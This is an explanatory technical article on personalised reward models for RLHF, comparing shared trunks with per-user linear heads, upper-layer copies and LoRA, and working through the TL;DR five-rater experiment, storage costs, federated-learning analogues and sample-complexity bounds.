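# Reward models with shared layers and a personal head for each user

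## Reward models, shared layers and personal heads

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it to give higher rewards to the answers people prefer. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn language models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training teaches a language model to produce answers with high rewards. Developers usually use one reward model for everyone, but a personalised reward model can score the same answer differently for different people. In one common design, all users share most of the network, and developers fit only a small part, the personal head, to each user.

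The design assumes that one person will rarely supply enough comparisons to train a large network, but may supply enough to train a small part of one if other people's comparisons have already trained the rest. Few studies have tested this assumption by directly comparing the design with a model fine-tuned separately for each user.

### How comparisons train a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward model whose design later work largely kept. They took a language model they had already trained to summarise Reddit posts, added a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs a single number, and trained the resulting model on pairs of summaries from which a human labeller had picked the better one.

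A rule has to connect the scores to the choices, and nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers y and y', it reads:

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set one afterwards by shifting the scores so that the summaries written by the Reddit posters averaged zero. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. This penalty is 0.29 when that probability is 0.75, and 1.39 when it is 0.25. The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred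 answer higher.

### What a pooled model loses

The formula above has no term for the person choosing. A pooled model is a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows its drawback with a simple case. Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that could tell users apart would disappoint nobody, provided each user's preference is firm.

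They also state this as an inequality. Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers the first answer. A choice made before the user is known matches that user's preference with probability at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. A choice made afterwards can match it with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller. In the 51/49 case, the two values are 0.51 and 1.

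Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a pooled reward model with no limit on its flexibility reproduces the vote share on each pair in its training data. A vote of 51 to 49 corresponds to a score difference of 0.04, which is almost the same as the difference of zero the model would learn if every user found the two answers equally good. The scores therefore cannot distinguish sharply divided users from indifferent ones. The errors are also larger for minorities. With two groups of users, the pooled probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by size, so it is nine times as far from the probability for a 10% minority as from the probability for the majority.

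How much this matters depends on how often people really disagree. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared each personal ranking with the ranking from all users together. With Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation averaged only 0.04, and for 57% of users it was near zero or negative. With Elo ratings, the system used in chess, it averaged 0.43. The gap between the two averages is a reason for caution about the method. Rankings built from one person's votes are also noisy, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably not a difference in taste.

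### The trunk and the linear head

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. The trunk is the set of layers that all users share. It turns a prompt and an answer into a list of d numbers, called features and written φ(x, y). In the simplest design the personal head is a linear head: a vector of weights, one per feature, whose weighted sum of the features is the user's reward. For user u with weights w_u,

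r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

and the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P_u(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(w_u · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y')))

Barreto and colleagues use this form, as do Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

In a small example, the trunk has only two features, and the features of two answers differ by (0.8, −0.5). The first answer therefore has more of the first feature and less of the second. These could be imagined as detail and warmth, though learned features have no such labels. User A has weights (2, 1), so A's reward difference is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1, and A prefers the first answer with probability 0.75. User B has weights (0.5, 2), so B's reward difference is 0.5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.6, and B prefers the first answer with probability 0.35. The trunk computes the same features for both users, so the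 opposite predictions come entirely from their different weights.

A pooled model trained equally on A and B would estimate a probability of about 0.55 that the first answer is preferred, and so predict that answer for both. It would be right 75% of the time for A and 35% for B, or 55% overall. With personal heads, the model would predict the second answer for B, raising accuracy to 65% for B and 70% overall. Accuracy cannot go higher on this pair, because the Bradley-Terry model treats each person's choices as partly random.

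The weakness of this design is that a linear head can only reweight the features it receives, so it cannot restore a distinction that the trunk has dropped. If the trunk gave both answers in the example above identical features, the difference would be (0, 0) and the prediction would be 0.5 for every user, whatever their weights.

### Two kinds of frozen trunk

That makes the trunk's own training important. A frozen trunk, whose weights stay unchanged while the head is trained, may or may not have been trained on preferences beforehand. In some systems it never has been, so its features come from learning to predict or write text, and people's comparisons affect only the head. For one version of the model they tested, Park and colleagues froze an entire language model, which had been fine-tuned on summaries but not on comparisons, and trained a final linear layer.

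In other systems, the designers first train the trunk on comparisons pooled from many users and then freeze it. Barreto and colleagues do this with each comparison labeled by rater, learning the features and all the raters' weight vectors together. When a new person arrives, the features stay fixed and only that person's weights need fitting. Designers can also train an ordinary pooled model first, without rater identities, and add personal heads later. But if half the raters like a feature and half dislike it, its average weight is near zero, so the pooled training does little to develop it, even though a personal head would need exactly that feature.

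Results for seen users, whose comparisons helped train the trunk, mean something different from results for unseen users, who arrive after it is frozen. Results for unseen users can be good only if their tastes can be built from features learned on other people.

### From the upper layers to the whole network

A personal head can be larger than a vector. An upper-layer head is a copy of the network's top layers trained on one user's data, so it can learn new features as well as new weights on existing ones. Lowering the cut, the layer where the shared or frozen part of the network ends, gives the head more freedom but also more weights to learn. A linear head on 32 features, a size that Barreto and colleagues often use, has 32 weights per user, while a copy of the top 30% of the layers in a model with eight billion weights has roughly two billion. Studies disagree on how much of the network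 to share.

With the cut at the very bottom nothing remains in common. This is full per-user fine-tuning, which trains every weight of a separate copy of the model on one user's data. It is the most flexible option and the hardest to pay for, in storage and in comparisons. Researchers therefore often replace it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes an existing weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

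W' = W + BA

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, B is n_out by k and A is k by n_in, where k is small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold k(n_in + n_out) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width and uses k = 8. A square matrix of that width has about 16.8 million weights, and its LoRA has 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

Per-user LoRA gives each user such a set of thin matrices. Unlike a personal head, these can change layers throughout the network, so there is no single point above which everything is personal. Per-user LoRA often stands in for full per-user fine-tuning, but a shared trunk that beats the first may not beat the second. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four language models, but they were adapting models to tasks, which usually come with far more data than one person's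 comparisons. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, call it impractical to store LoRA weights for every user, let alone a copy of the model, or to gather enough data to train them.

### Models that take the user as an input

A second family of methods personalises the reward model without personal weights, by using one network for everyone and including information about the user in its input.

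Li and colleagues' version, P-RLHF, learns an embedding for each user, a small block of numbers that joins the text of the prompt at the input. A known user's embedding can be the sum of a generic part and a personal offset. A new user gets only the generic part, so without a written description of their preferences, they receive unpersonalised answers. Li and colleagues mostly apply the idea to the language model, which they train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

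*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a user's vector from a few of their comparisons. An encoder network takes these comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over possible vectors. The reward model then combines a vector drawn from this distribution with its representation of the answer. The model needs no further training for a new user, only some of their comparisons. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) takes a similar approach for groups. Its model receives some of a group's earlier preferences as context and predicts the rest, and it is trained to do this on groups whose data is split in the same way.

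A linear head also amounts to one vector per user, so the border between the families is not sharp. But a linear head multiplies the features by this vector only once, at the end, whereas VPL passes the vector and the features through further layers together. The vector in VPL can therefore change the reward in ways that a weighted sum of the features cannot.

### Whose choices the datasets hold

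Four datasets recur in the experiments, and two of them record the choices of real people. One is the Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which contains 64,832 choices between summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected from hired labellers. Each comparison includes the worker's ID, so Park and colleagues could pick the five most active workers and use 5,373 training comparisons from each. That is an unusual amount of data per person, but Stiennon and colleagues had trained the labellers to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary, not their own taste. The labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). Some of the remaining differences between workers may be error rather than taste.

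By contrast, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, often on values or controversies, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what a good answer was. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier, and researchers can turn the ratings into comparisons by ranking them. The dataset leaves much more room for individual taste, but each person contributed only about five conversations and 46 rated answers.

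The users in the other two datasets are simulated. PersonalLLM pairs 10,402 prompts with eight answers each, all from strong language models. Zollo and colleagues scored every answer with ten existing reward models and defined a user as a random set of weights on those ten scores. They do not claim that the results closely resemble human behaviour. A further limitation here is that a linear head also computes a weighted sum of shared scores, so these users satisfy its central assumption by construction.

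Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers on four attributes. The smaller version has two invented users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one. The larger version has four users, one for each attribute. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed or were undecided. With two users, any score that ignores the user is then right for one and wrong for the other, and their pooled model, built on the small language model GPT-2, reached 49.84% accuracy. A gain over the pooled model on this dataset measures how well a method tells invented users apart when the filter has determined how often they disagree.

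## How many layers to freeze

Using the choices of five real raters, Park and colleagues found that a cut 70% of the way up the network worked better than one at the very top. How this result should affect the design depends on whether the raters shared the layers above the cut or each had a separate copy. In a model with eight billion weights, separate copies would take about half a million times as much storage per user as shared layers.

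### Two cuts and five raters

The raters were the five most active TL;DR workers. Park and colleagues randomly sampled each rater's training comparisons down to 5,373, the number available from the least active of the five, for a total of 26,865. The same procedure on the validation part of the dataset left 1,238 per rater, or 6,190 in all. Park and colleagues used two language models, GPT-J 6B and Meta's Llama-3 8B, which have six billion and eight billion weights. They started from versions fine-tuned to write summaries and added a linear layer to each that outputs the reward.

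For the 70% cut, they froze the first 70% of the language model's layers and trained the rest of the network on the comparisons. For the 100% cut, they froze all the layers and trained only the new linear layer. They combined the cuts with two kinds of personalisation, fitting a reward function either to each rater or, in clustering, to each of two groups of raters. The baseline was a pooled model trained with the original RLHF method. They repeated the experiment three times and measured pairwise accuracy on the validation comparisons.

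With Llama-3 8B, both kinds of personalisation at the 70% cut differed significantly from the pooled model (t-test, p < 0.006). Park and colleagues report no significance test for GPT-J. They also found that personalisation did worse at the 100% cut than at 70%, and concluded that a personalised reward model has to learn its representation and not just a final layer.

A statistically significant gain can still be small. If the test compared three runs of one method with three runs of another, a p-value of 0.006 corresponds to a gap of about 4.3 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, a gain of 0.43 points is enough. The test also accounts only for randomness in training, because every run used the same five raters. Another five might disagree with one another more or less, which would change the gain from personalisation. All five were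 seen users, so the experiment gives no information about unseen users.

The comparison with the pooled model may also mix two effects. If the pooled model trained all its layers, it lacked both the personal weights and the frozen layers of the 70% versions. Freezing alone can improve accuracy, because a model with fewer trainable weights can memorise less of its training data. A pooled model with the same 70% of its layers frozen would have separated the two effects.

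The clustered version divided five raters into two groups, so at least three raters must have shared a reward function, yet it still differed significantly from the pooled model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from distinguishing two broad kinds of rater, which requires much less data than learning what makes each person different.

The experiment did not include full per-user fine-tuning as a baseline, so it can support the claim that personalisation helped compared with one model for everybody, but not the claim that sharing the lower layers is better than training a separate model for each rater. It also tested only two cuts, which is too few to show whether accuracy rises or falls steadily between them, and the best cut could be at 50% or 90%. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later re-ran the design on the same five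 raters but kept the cut at 70%.

### Shared or personal upper layers

Park and colleagues do not state, in the main text or in the appendix on the experiment, whether the raters shared the upper 30% of the network. Their theory points to sharing. It defines the reward of user i as

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(φ(x, y))

where φ is a fixed set of features, ψ is a function that all users share and that the comparisons train, and θ_i is a vector of weights for user i. The frozen layers cannot be ψ, because ψ has to learn. The natural match is for the frozen 70% to be φ, the trainable 30% to be ψ, and the final linear layer to be θ_i. In that case, the personal head is a linear head, and the trunk is the whole language model, whose upper part learned from all five raters.

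Liu and colleagues instead interpret the frozen 70% as the shared representation and the remaining 30% as personalised heads, which would give each rater a separate copy of the upper layers. One sentence in the original paper supports this reading. Park and colleagues write that they used the frozen layers' outputs as the representation, which suggests that everything above those layers belongs to the head.

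The experiment supports different conclusions under the two interpretations. If the raters shared the upper layers, both cuts used linear heads and differed only in whether part of the trunk was trained on comparisons. The better result at 70% then supports training the trunk on preferences, but not making the personal head larger.

If each rater had a separate copy of the upper layers, the better result supports larger heads. But the raters' models would then have shared hardly any preference data. The lower layers never learned from comparisons, and each copy of the upper layers would have learned from only one person's comparisons, unless the copies started from a pooled model. The method would be close to full fine-tuning for each user, except that the lower layers are frozen, and its advantage over the pooled model would be evidence for training people's models separately.

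### The cost of storing each head

The two interpretations also require very different resources. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and each outputs 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Most of a layer's weights are in seven matrices. Four belong to attention, which combines information from different tokens. Two of these have 4,096 × 4,096 weights each and two have 4,096 × 1,024 each, for a total of 41.9 million. The other three form the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They have 4,096 × 14,336 weights each, or 176.2 million together. A layer therefore has about 218 million weights.

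Freezing 70% of 32 layers means freezing 22 and leaving ten for each user. Those ten layers have about 2.2 billion weights, which take up 4.4 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. A linear head has one weight for each of the 4,096 features and takes up 8 KB. For comparison, the table also includes a full copy of the reward model and a per-user LoRA of rank 32 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, the setting Liu and colleagues used. The full copy has 7.5 billion weights instead of eight billion because a reward model does not need the final matrix that predicts words.

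| Personal part | Weights per user | Storage per user | Storage for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,096 | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| Per-user LoRA, rank 32 | 13.6 million | 27 MB | 27 TB |
| Copy of the top ten layers | 2.2 billion | 4.4 GB | 4,400 TB |
| Full copy of the reward model | 7.5 billion | 15 GB | 15,000 TB |

Copies of the top ten layers for four users take up more space than one complete reward model. Each additional personal layer adds 0.44 GB per user. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce each ten-layer copy to 1.1 GB, which is still about 130,000 times the size of a linear head at 16 bits. A company could afford such copies for a few dozen important customers or a small number of user groups, but hardly for every user of a popular chatbot.

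### Reusing the trunk's output

A shared trunk can also save computation. Suppose a system has to score one answer for 100 users. With linear heads, it runs the text through the 32 layers once and then computes 100 weighted sums, which take very little computation by comparison. With personal copies of the top ten layers, it runs the 22 shared layers once and the ten upper layers 100 times, for a total of 1,022 layer runs. With 100 separate models, it needs 3,200. Sharing only the lower 22 layers can never reduce computation by more than a factor of 3.2 compared with separate models, however many users there are, because the other ten layers have to run again for each user.

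Per-user LoRA does badly on this measure despite its small size. If each user's LoRA changes the first layer, the outputs of all later layers differ between users, so the system again has to compute all 3,200 layers.

The amount of data to keep for reuse also depends on where the shared trunk ends. A linear head usually needs only the trunk's output at the last token of the answer, which is 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB. Personal upper layers contain attention, so they need the trunk's output at every token, which takes 4.1 MB for a prompt and answer totaling 500 tokens.

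In ordinary chat, the system can reuse less of the trunk's output, because people ask different questions and receive different answers. It can still process texts from many users together in the shared layers, since the weights are the same for everyone, but above the cut it needs each user's own weights. An 80 GB graphics processor could hold the shared 22 layers of Llama-3 8B and at most 15 personal copies of the top ten, even before setting aside memory for computation. The linear heads of a million users, by contrast, would take up 8 GB.

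Reusing the trunk's outputs between users is most valuable when many people choose from the same set of answers, as when a system ranks a fixed collection of texts for each reader. Reuse also helps in training, because a frozen trunk always gives the same output for the same text. Developers can run each of a user's comparisons through it once, store the results, and fit the head without running the trunk again. For the 5,373 training comparisons of one TL;DR rater, the stored outputs would take up 88 MB with a linear head, or 44 GB with personal upper layers and texts of 500 tokens.

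The disadvantage is that a head works only with the trunk it was fitted to. If developers improve the trunk, its features change and each head's old weights no longer apply. The developers then have to refit every head, which requires having kept every user's comparisons.

### What a late cut rules out

Freezing every layer below a linear head always takes the fewest resources, but a linear head restricts how users can differ. It has trouble with preferences that depend on the prompt, as well as those that rely on features the trunk lacks.

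A user might like long answers to technical questions and short answers to personal ones. The trunk has one feature for the answer's length, ℓ, and another, t, that is 1 for technical questions and 0 for personal ones. With weights w_1 and w_2, the user's reward is w_1ℓ + w_2t. But the two answers in a comparison reply to the same prompt, so t is the same for both and cancels out. If their lengths are ℓ and ℓ', the difference in reward is w_1(ℓ − ℓ'), whatever the topic. The model therefore always predicts that the user prefers the longer answer if w_1 is positive, or the shorter one if w_1 is negative, and is right for only one of the two kinds of question.

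The problem disappears if the trunk has a feature for the product ℓt. Weights of −1 on ℓ and 2 on ℓt give a reward of −ℓ for personal questions and +ℓ for technical ones, as the user wants. Personal upper layers could construct the product from ℓ and t, but a linear head can use it only if the trunk already computes it.

Real trunks have thousands of features, many of which combine the prompt with the answer, so a linear head may be able to express a preference like this. The weaker result at the 100% cut suggests that the features of a language model trained only to write summaries did not cover enough of what separated good summaries from bad ones for these raters. One possible reason is that the top layers of a language model mainly serve to predict the next word, and may drop information about quality that lower layers still carry. A linear head that reads the output of a middle layer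 would test this without making each user's head larger. Neither cut does this, because at 100% the head reads the top layer, and at 70% the layers above the cut were trained as well.

### What an early cut needs in data

A copy of the top ten layers has about 400,000 weights for each of the 5,373 comparisons from a TL;DR rater. A linear head has fewer weights than there are comparisons. For a typical PRISM participant, with about 46 rated answers, even a linear head has almost 90 times as many weights as answers.

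With so many weights, a good fit to the training data is only weak evidence that the model will predict new choices. A classical result on linear classifiers is that a linear head with d weights can almost always reproduce any pattern of choices on somewhat fewer than 2d comparisons, as long as the features have no special structure. For 4,096 features, the limit is about 8,000 comparisons. A linear head could therefore fit all 5,373 choices of a rater who had tossed a coin each time, but its accuracy on new comparisons would be 50%. Personal upper layers could memorise far more comparisons.

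Developers can limit this overfitting without moving the cut. For a linear head, they can reduce the number of features, as Barreto and colleagues do when they use 32. For personal upper layers, they can start each user's copy from the same shared weights W_0 and penalise departures from them:

loss for user u = comparison loss + λ‖W_u − W_0‖²

Here ‖W_u − W_0‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Adjusting λ gives a range of options, from almost freezing the layers when λ is very large to training them without restriction when λ is zero. Users who have supplied more comparisons can have a smaller λ. The penalty does not save storage, since each user still needs a full copy of the layers.

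*Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (2020) describes a related method by Yu and colleagues for users with little data. The shared model acts as a teacher, and the personal model learns to match the teacher's outputs as well as the user's own data. In a reward model, this would keep a user's scores close to the shared model's unless the user's comparisons gave clear evidence of a difference. However, it could also pull the scores of users with unusual tastes towards those of the majority.

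### Personalization layers in federated learning

Researchers in federated learning studied where to split a model into shared and personal layers before personalised reward models existed. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train a model together without sending their data to a central server. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), the server sends the same model to all devices, each device trains it on local data, and the server averages the results. If the data differ a lot between devices, the averaged model may suit none of them well.

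In 2019, Arivazhagan and colleagues proposed a method called FedPer, which keeps the upper layers of the network personal. *The Internet of Federated Things (IoFT)* (2021), a survey of the field, writes the network as a chain of weight matrices:

f(x) = W_l σ(W_{l−1} σ(… σ(W_1 x)))

where σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The matrices W_1 to W_B are shared, and those from W_{B+1} upwards are personal, so the cut is the number B. In each round, the server sends the shared layers to the devices. Each device puts its own personal layers on top, trains the combined network on local data, and sends back only the shared layers, which the server averages.

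FedPer's shared layers keep learning, unlike those in the experiment on TL;DR raters. Each round of training adapts them to work with many personal heads. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* contrasts this with ordinary transfer learning, in which developers train the entire network on everybody's data and then retrain some or all of the layers for each user. Like any pooled training, that first step does little to develop the features on which users disagree. Which layers to share and which to freeze are therefore separate choices, although a single figure such as 70% can hide the difference.

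*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) reports that FedPer was much more accurate than FedAvg, especially when the data differed strongly between devices. FedPer was even more accurate on such data than when all devices had similar data, which the survey describes as surprising. A likely explanation is that these experiments often create differences by giving each device only a few classes of image, which makes the task easier because the personal layers have fewer classes to tell apart. Differences in taste don't make the task easier in this way, because a user with unusual preferences still has to choose between the same answers as everyone else. The gains on image data are therefore a poor guide to the gains from personal reward models.

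Liang and colleagues proposed the opposite arrangement, LG-FedAvg, with personal lower layers and shared upper layers. Each device learns its own representation of its inputs, and a shared model processes that representation. This makes sense when the inputs differ between devices, as they might with photographs from different cameras. Users of a reward model mostly differ in which answers they like, while the text of a given answer is the same for all of them. This is a reason to share the lower layers, which process the text, and personalise the upper ones.

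*Federated Two Stage Decoupling With Adaptive Personalization Layers* (2023) calls the number of personal layers a critical factor in the success of federated learning methods that use them. However, reward models can't simply copy a fixed percentage from federated learning, because its image networks are much smaller than language models and a device may hold far more labelled examples than a chatbot user will supply.

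### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Besides overfitting, an early cut can make the model worse on new kinds of input. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that training more layers can have this effect even when it improves the model on familiar input. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a linear head. On ten image datasets, they tested the models on images like those in the training data and on images of a different kind. Compared with linear probing, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on familiar images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar images from 66% to 59%.

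The loss of accuracy can be explained with a simplified model in which a matrix B turns an input x into features and a vector v turns the features into a prediction, v · Bx. Training changes B only in directions that occur in the training inputs. If a direction u is at right angles to all of them, the gradient of the training loss has no component along u, so the features Bu do not change. The head v adapts to the features that have changed, and it no longer suits the old features that B still produces for inputs in the unchanged directions.

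For example, suppose that inputs have two numbers and the only pretrained feature is 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2. The correct prediction is exactly twice this feature, so only the head has to learn. All training inputs lie along the first axis, such as (1, 0), for which the correct prediction is 1.2. Linear probing finds the head weight v = 2, which also gives the correct prediction of 1.6 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1). Fine-tuning from v = 0 with very small steps changes the head and the feature together, ending with v at about 1.02 and the feature at about 1.18x_1 + 0.8x_2. It still predicts 1.2 for (1, 0), but it predicts 0.81 for (0, 1), about half the correct value.

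More data along the first axis would not help, because the model already fits it perfectly. Stopping training early would not help either. Kumar and colleagues show that, in their simplified setting, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on unfamiliar inputs at every point in training.

A personal reward model could have the same problem. If someone has compared only answers about cooking, fine-tuning the upper layers on those choices might improve predictions about recipes but make scores for other topics, such as politics or medicine, less reliable. This is an inference from image classification, since Kumar and colleagues did not study preferences. The TL;DR experiment could hardly have detected the problem, because its training and validation comparisons came from the same raters doing the same task. That is much closer to the case where test images resemble the training images,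 in which training more layers also helped.

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were weaker, or when the new images closely resembled the old ones. The first case may apply to reward models. The result at the 100% cut suggests that the features of a language model never trained on comparisons predict preference poorly, in which case changing them would do less harm. The risk is greater with a trunk already trained on many people's comparisons, because its features predict preference better.

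Kumar and colleagues also tested a remedy, fitting the linear head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. The head is then nearly right when fine-tuning begins, so the errors are small and the features need to change little. In the example above, training would start from v = 2 with no error, so the feature would not change. On the image datasets, this method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. It was 1 percentage point more accurate on familiar images and 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The total computation was about the same, because fitting a linear head takes little computation.

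The same order would suit personal heads. Every user could begin with a linear head, and developers could add personal upper layers only for people who supply enough comparisons to justify the storage. Those people are hard to identify from their own data. With ten comparisons held out for testing, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, far more than the likely difference between two cuts (the points where shared layers end and personal ones begin). Developers would have to group users by how many comparisons they had supplied, compare cuts on each group's pooled held-out choices, and use the best cut for everyone in that group.

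## When pooling users saves data

The number of comparisons a personal head needs depends partly on what developers have already learned from other people. Park and colleagues worked out how much data pooling could save for a shared trunk with linear heads. Pooling can greatly reduce the data needed to learn which features matter to people in general, but not the data needed to learn how much one particular person cares about each feature.

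### Fitting the trunk and the heads together

Their theory uses the reward function from the previous section:

r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(φ(x, y))

The fixed features φ are d numbers. The shared function ψ reduces them to k numbers, where k is much smaller than d, so each user's linear head θ_i has k weights. Each of the N users supplies n comparisons.

In the simplest version, ψ multiplies the d features by a matrix A with k rows and d columns. Each user's reward is still a weighted sum of the original d features, but the d weights must be a linear combination of the k rows of A. If k is 2, all users share the same two rows and differ only in how much of each they use.

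Park and colleagues fit ψ and all the heads together by maximum likelihood. With the Bradley-Terry model, this means minimising the same penalty as for a pooled model, summed over users i and their comparisons j:

− Σ_i Σ_j log sigmoid(θ_i · (ψ(φ(preferred answer)) − ψ(φ(rejected answer))))

Every comparison affects both the shared layers ψ and the head of the user who made it. The method limits the length of each user's weight vector θ_i, because otherwise the weights would grow forever for any user whose choices the model can reproduce perfectly. The theorems concern the best possible fit, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

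For a new user, the developers freeze ψ and fit only the k weights of θ to that person's comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no local optima that are worse than the global one. However, more comparisons from the new user cannot correct errors in the frozen ψ.

### Shared costs and personal costs

Park and colleagues bound the reward a user loses because developers trained the language model on an estimated reward function instead of the true one. Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the compared answers cover the good ones, the bound is:

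(lost reward)² ≤ kC / (Nn) + k / n

C measures the complexity of the reward functions that the method can choose from, and is roughly the number of weights it has to learn for all users together. The term kC/(Nn) comes from learning the representation. Every user's comparisons reduce it, because Nn is the total number of comparisons. The term k/n comes from fitting the user's own vector, and only that user's comparisons reduce it. With k = 10, this term is 0.2 after 50 comparisons and 0.02 after 500, regardless of the number of other users.

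When ψ is a matrix, C is about dk + Nk, because the matrix has dk weights and each of the N heads has k. Suppose the features come from a model with d = 4,096, and let k = 10 and N = 1,000 users. The shared design then has 40,960 + 10,000 = 50,960 weights. Giving each user a separate linear head on all 4,096 features would require Nd = 4,096,000 weights, about 80 times as many.

The calculation compares sharing with fitting a separate linear head on all d features for each user, with the same frozen features φ in both cases. Fine-tuning a full model for each user could also change the features, so the calculation cannot show that a shared trunk predicts better than a separately fine-tuned model. A separate linear head may also need far fewer preference comparisons than it has weights if its developers penalise large weights.

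Having 80 times fewer weights also does not mean needing 80 times fewer comparisons. Putting the count into the bound gives

k(dk + Nk) / (Nn) = dk² / (Nn) + k² / n

which is about 410/n + 100/n in the example. Adding the personal cost of 10/n gives a total of about 520/n, compared with roughly 4,096/n for separate heads. By this rough calculation, which ignores the constants, the saving is about eightfold. It also takes more users to achieve. The shared design has fewer weights than separate heads from the 11th user onwards, but its bound is lower only from about the 103rd.

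The extra factor of k may come from the proof rather than the problem itself. Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the lost reward below the order of √(k/n). Even with unlimited users, their upper bound is √k times higher, or about three times when k is 10.

Sharing saves fewer weights if ψ is a large network. Suppose ψ is the top ten layers of Llama-3 8B, which have about 2.2 billion weights, and each user has a ten-weight head. This model would have fewer weights than separate linear heads only if there were more than half a million users. Counting weights exaggerates the complexity of large networks, which often learn from far fewer examples than they have weights. Still, the 80-fold figure applies to a small matrix on top of frozen features, not to a trunk whose upper layers are also trained.

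A related model gives the same division of costs without any statistical noise. In *One for All* (2022), each item is a point x in a space of d dimensions, each user has an ideal point u, and users prefer the item closer to their ideal point. Everyone measures distance in the same way, through a shared matrix M:

distance² = (x − u)ᵀ M (x − u)

The difference between two items' squared distances is linear in M and the vector v = −2Mu, which is the user's personal head. Suppose each comparison reveals this difference exactly, not just which item won. M has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries, and each user's v adds d more. With d = 10, a single user would need to answer at least 65 comparisons to determine both M and v. If 55 users shared the comparisons needed to determine M, each would need to answer at least 11. Adding more users could never reduce this minimum below 10.

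### What users must have in common

The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some ψ in the chosen class, together with a vector for each user, reproduces every user's true rewards exactly. If no such ψ exists, some error remains no matter how much data the developers collect. A larger k makes the assumption more plausible because it lets users differ in more ways, but it also increases the data needed to learn both ψ and each user's vector.

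Users also have to differ enough. Park and colleagues put the users' vectors side by side in a matrix and require the square of its k-th largest singular value to be at least of order N/k. This means that for every unit vector u in the k-dimensional space, the sum of (θ_i · u)² over all users must be at least a constant times N/k. If the users' vectors have length one and point evenly in all directions, the sum is exactly N/k for every u.

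Without this condition, the comparisons may not determine ψ. Suppose every user's vector is at right angles to some direction u. Adding any function g(x, y) to the representation along u then leaves every reward unchanged:

θ_i · (ψ + g u) = θ_i · ψ + g(θ_i · u) = θ_i · ψ

The joint fit does not determine g. The existing users' rewards do not depend on g, but a new user whose vector has a component along u would receive rewards that depend on whatever g the training happened to produce.

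The savings also depend on how evenly users' tastes are spread across the features. Suppose there are 1,000 users and two features, and 990 users care only about the first while ten care only about the second. If all their weights are 1, the sums for the two features are 990 and 10, while N/k is 500. The users' vectors span both dimensions, but in practice the model has to learn the second feature from ten people's comparisons. Pooling therefore saves much less data for a taste that few users share, even when the total number of users is large.

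The experiment with five TL;DR raters does not meet the diversity condition for any k above five, because five vectors span at most five dimensions. If the raters shared the upper layers, each had 4,096 weights in the final linear layer, so their weight vectors left at least 4,091 dimensions unspanned. If each rater had separate upper layers, there was no common ψ and the theorem did not apply.

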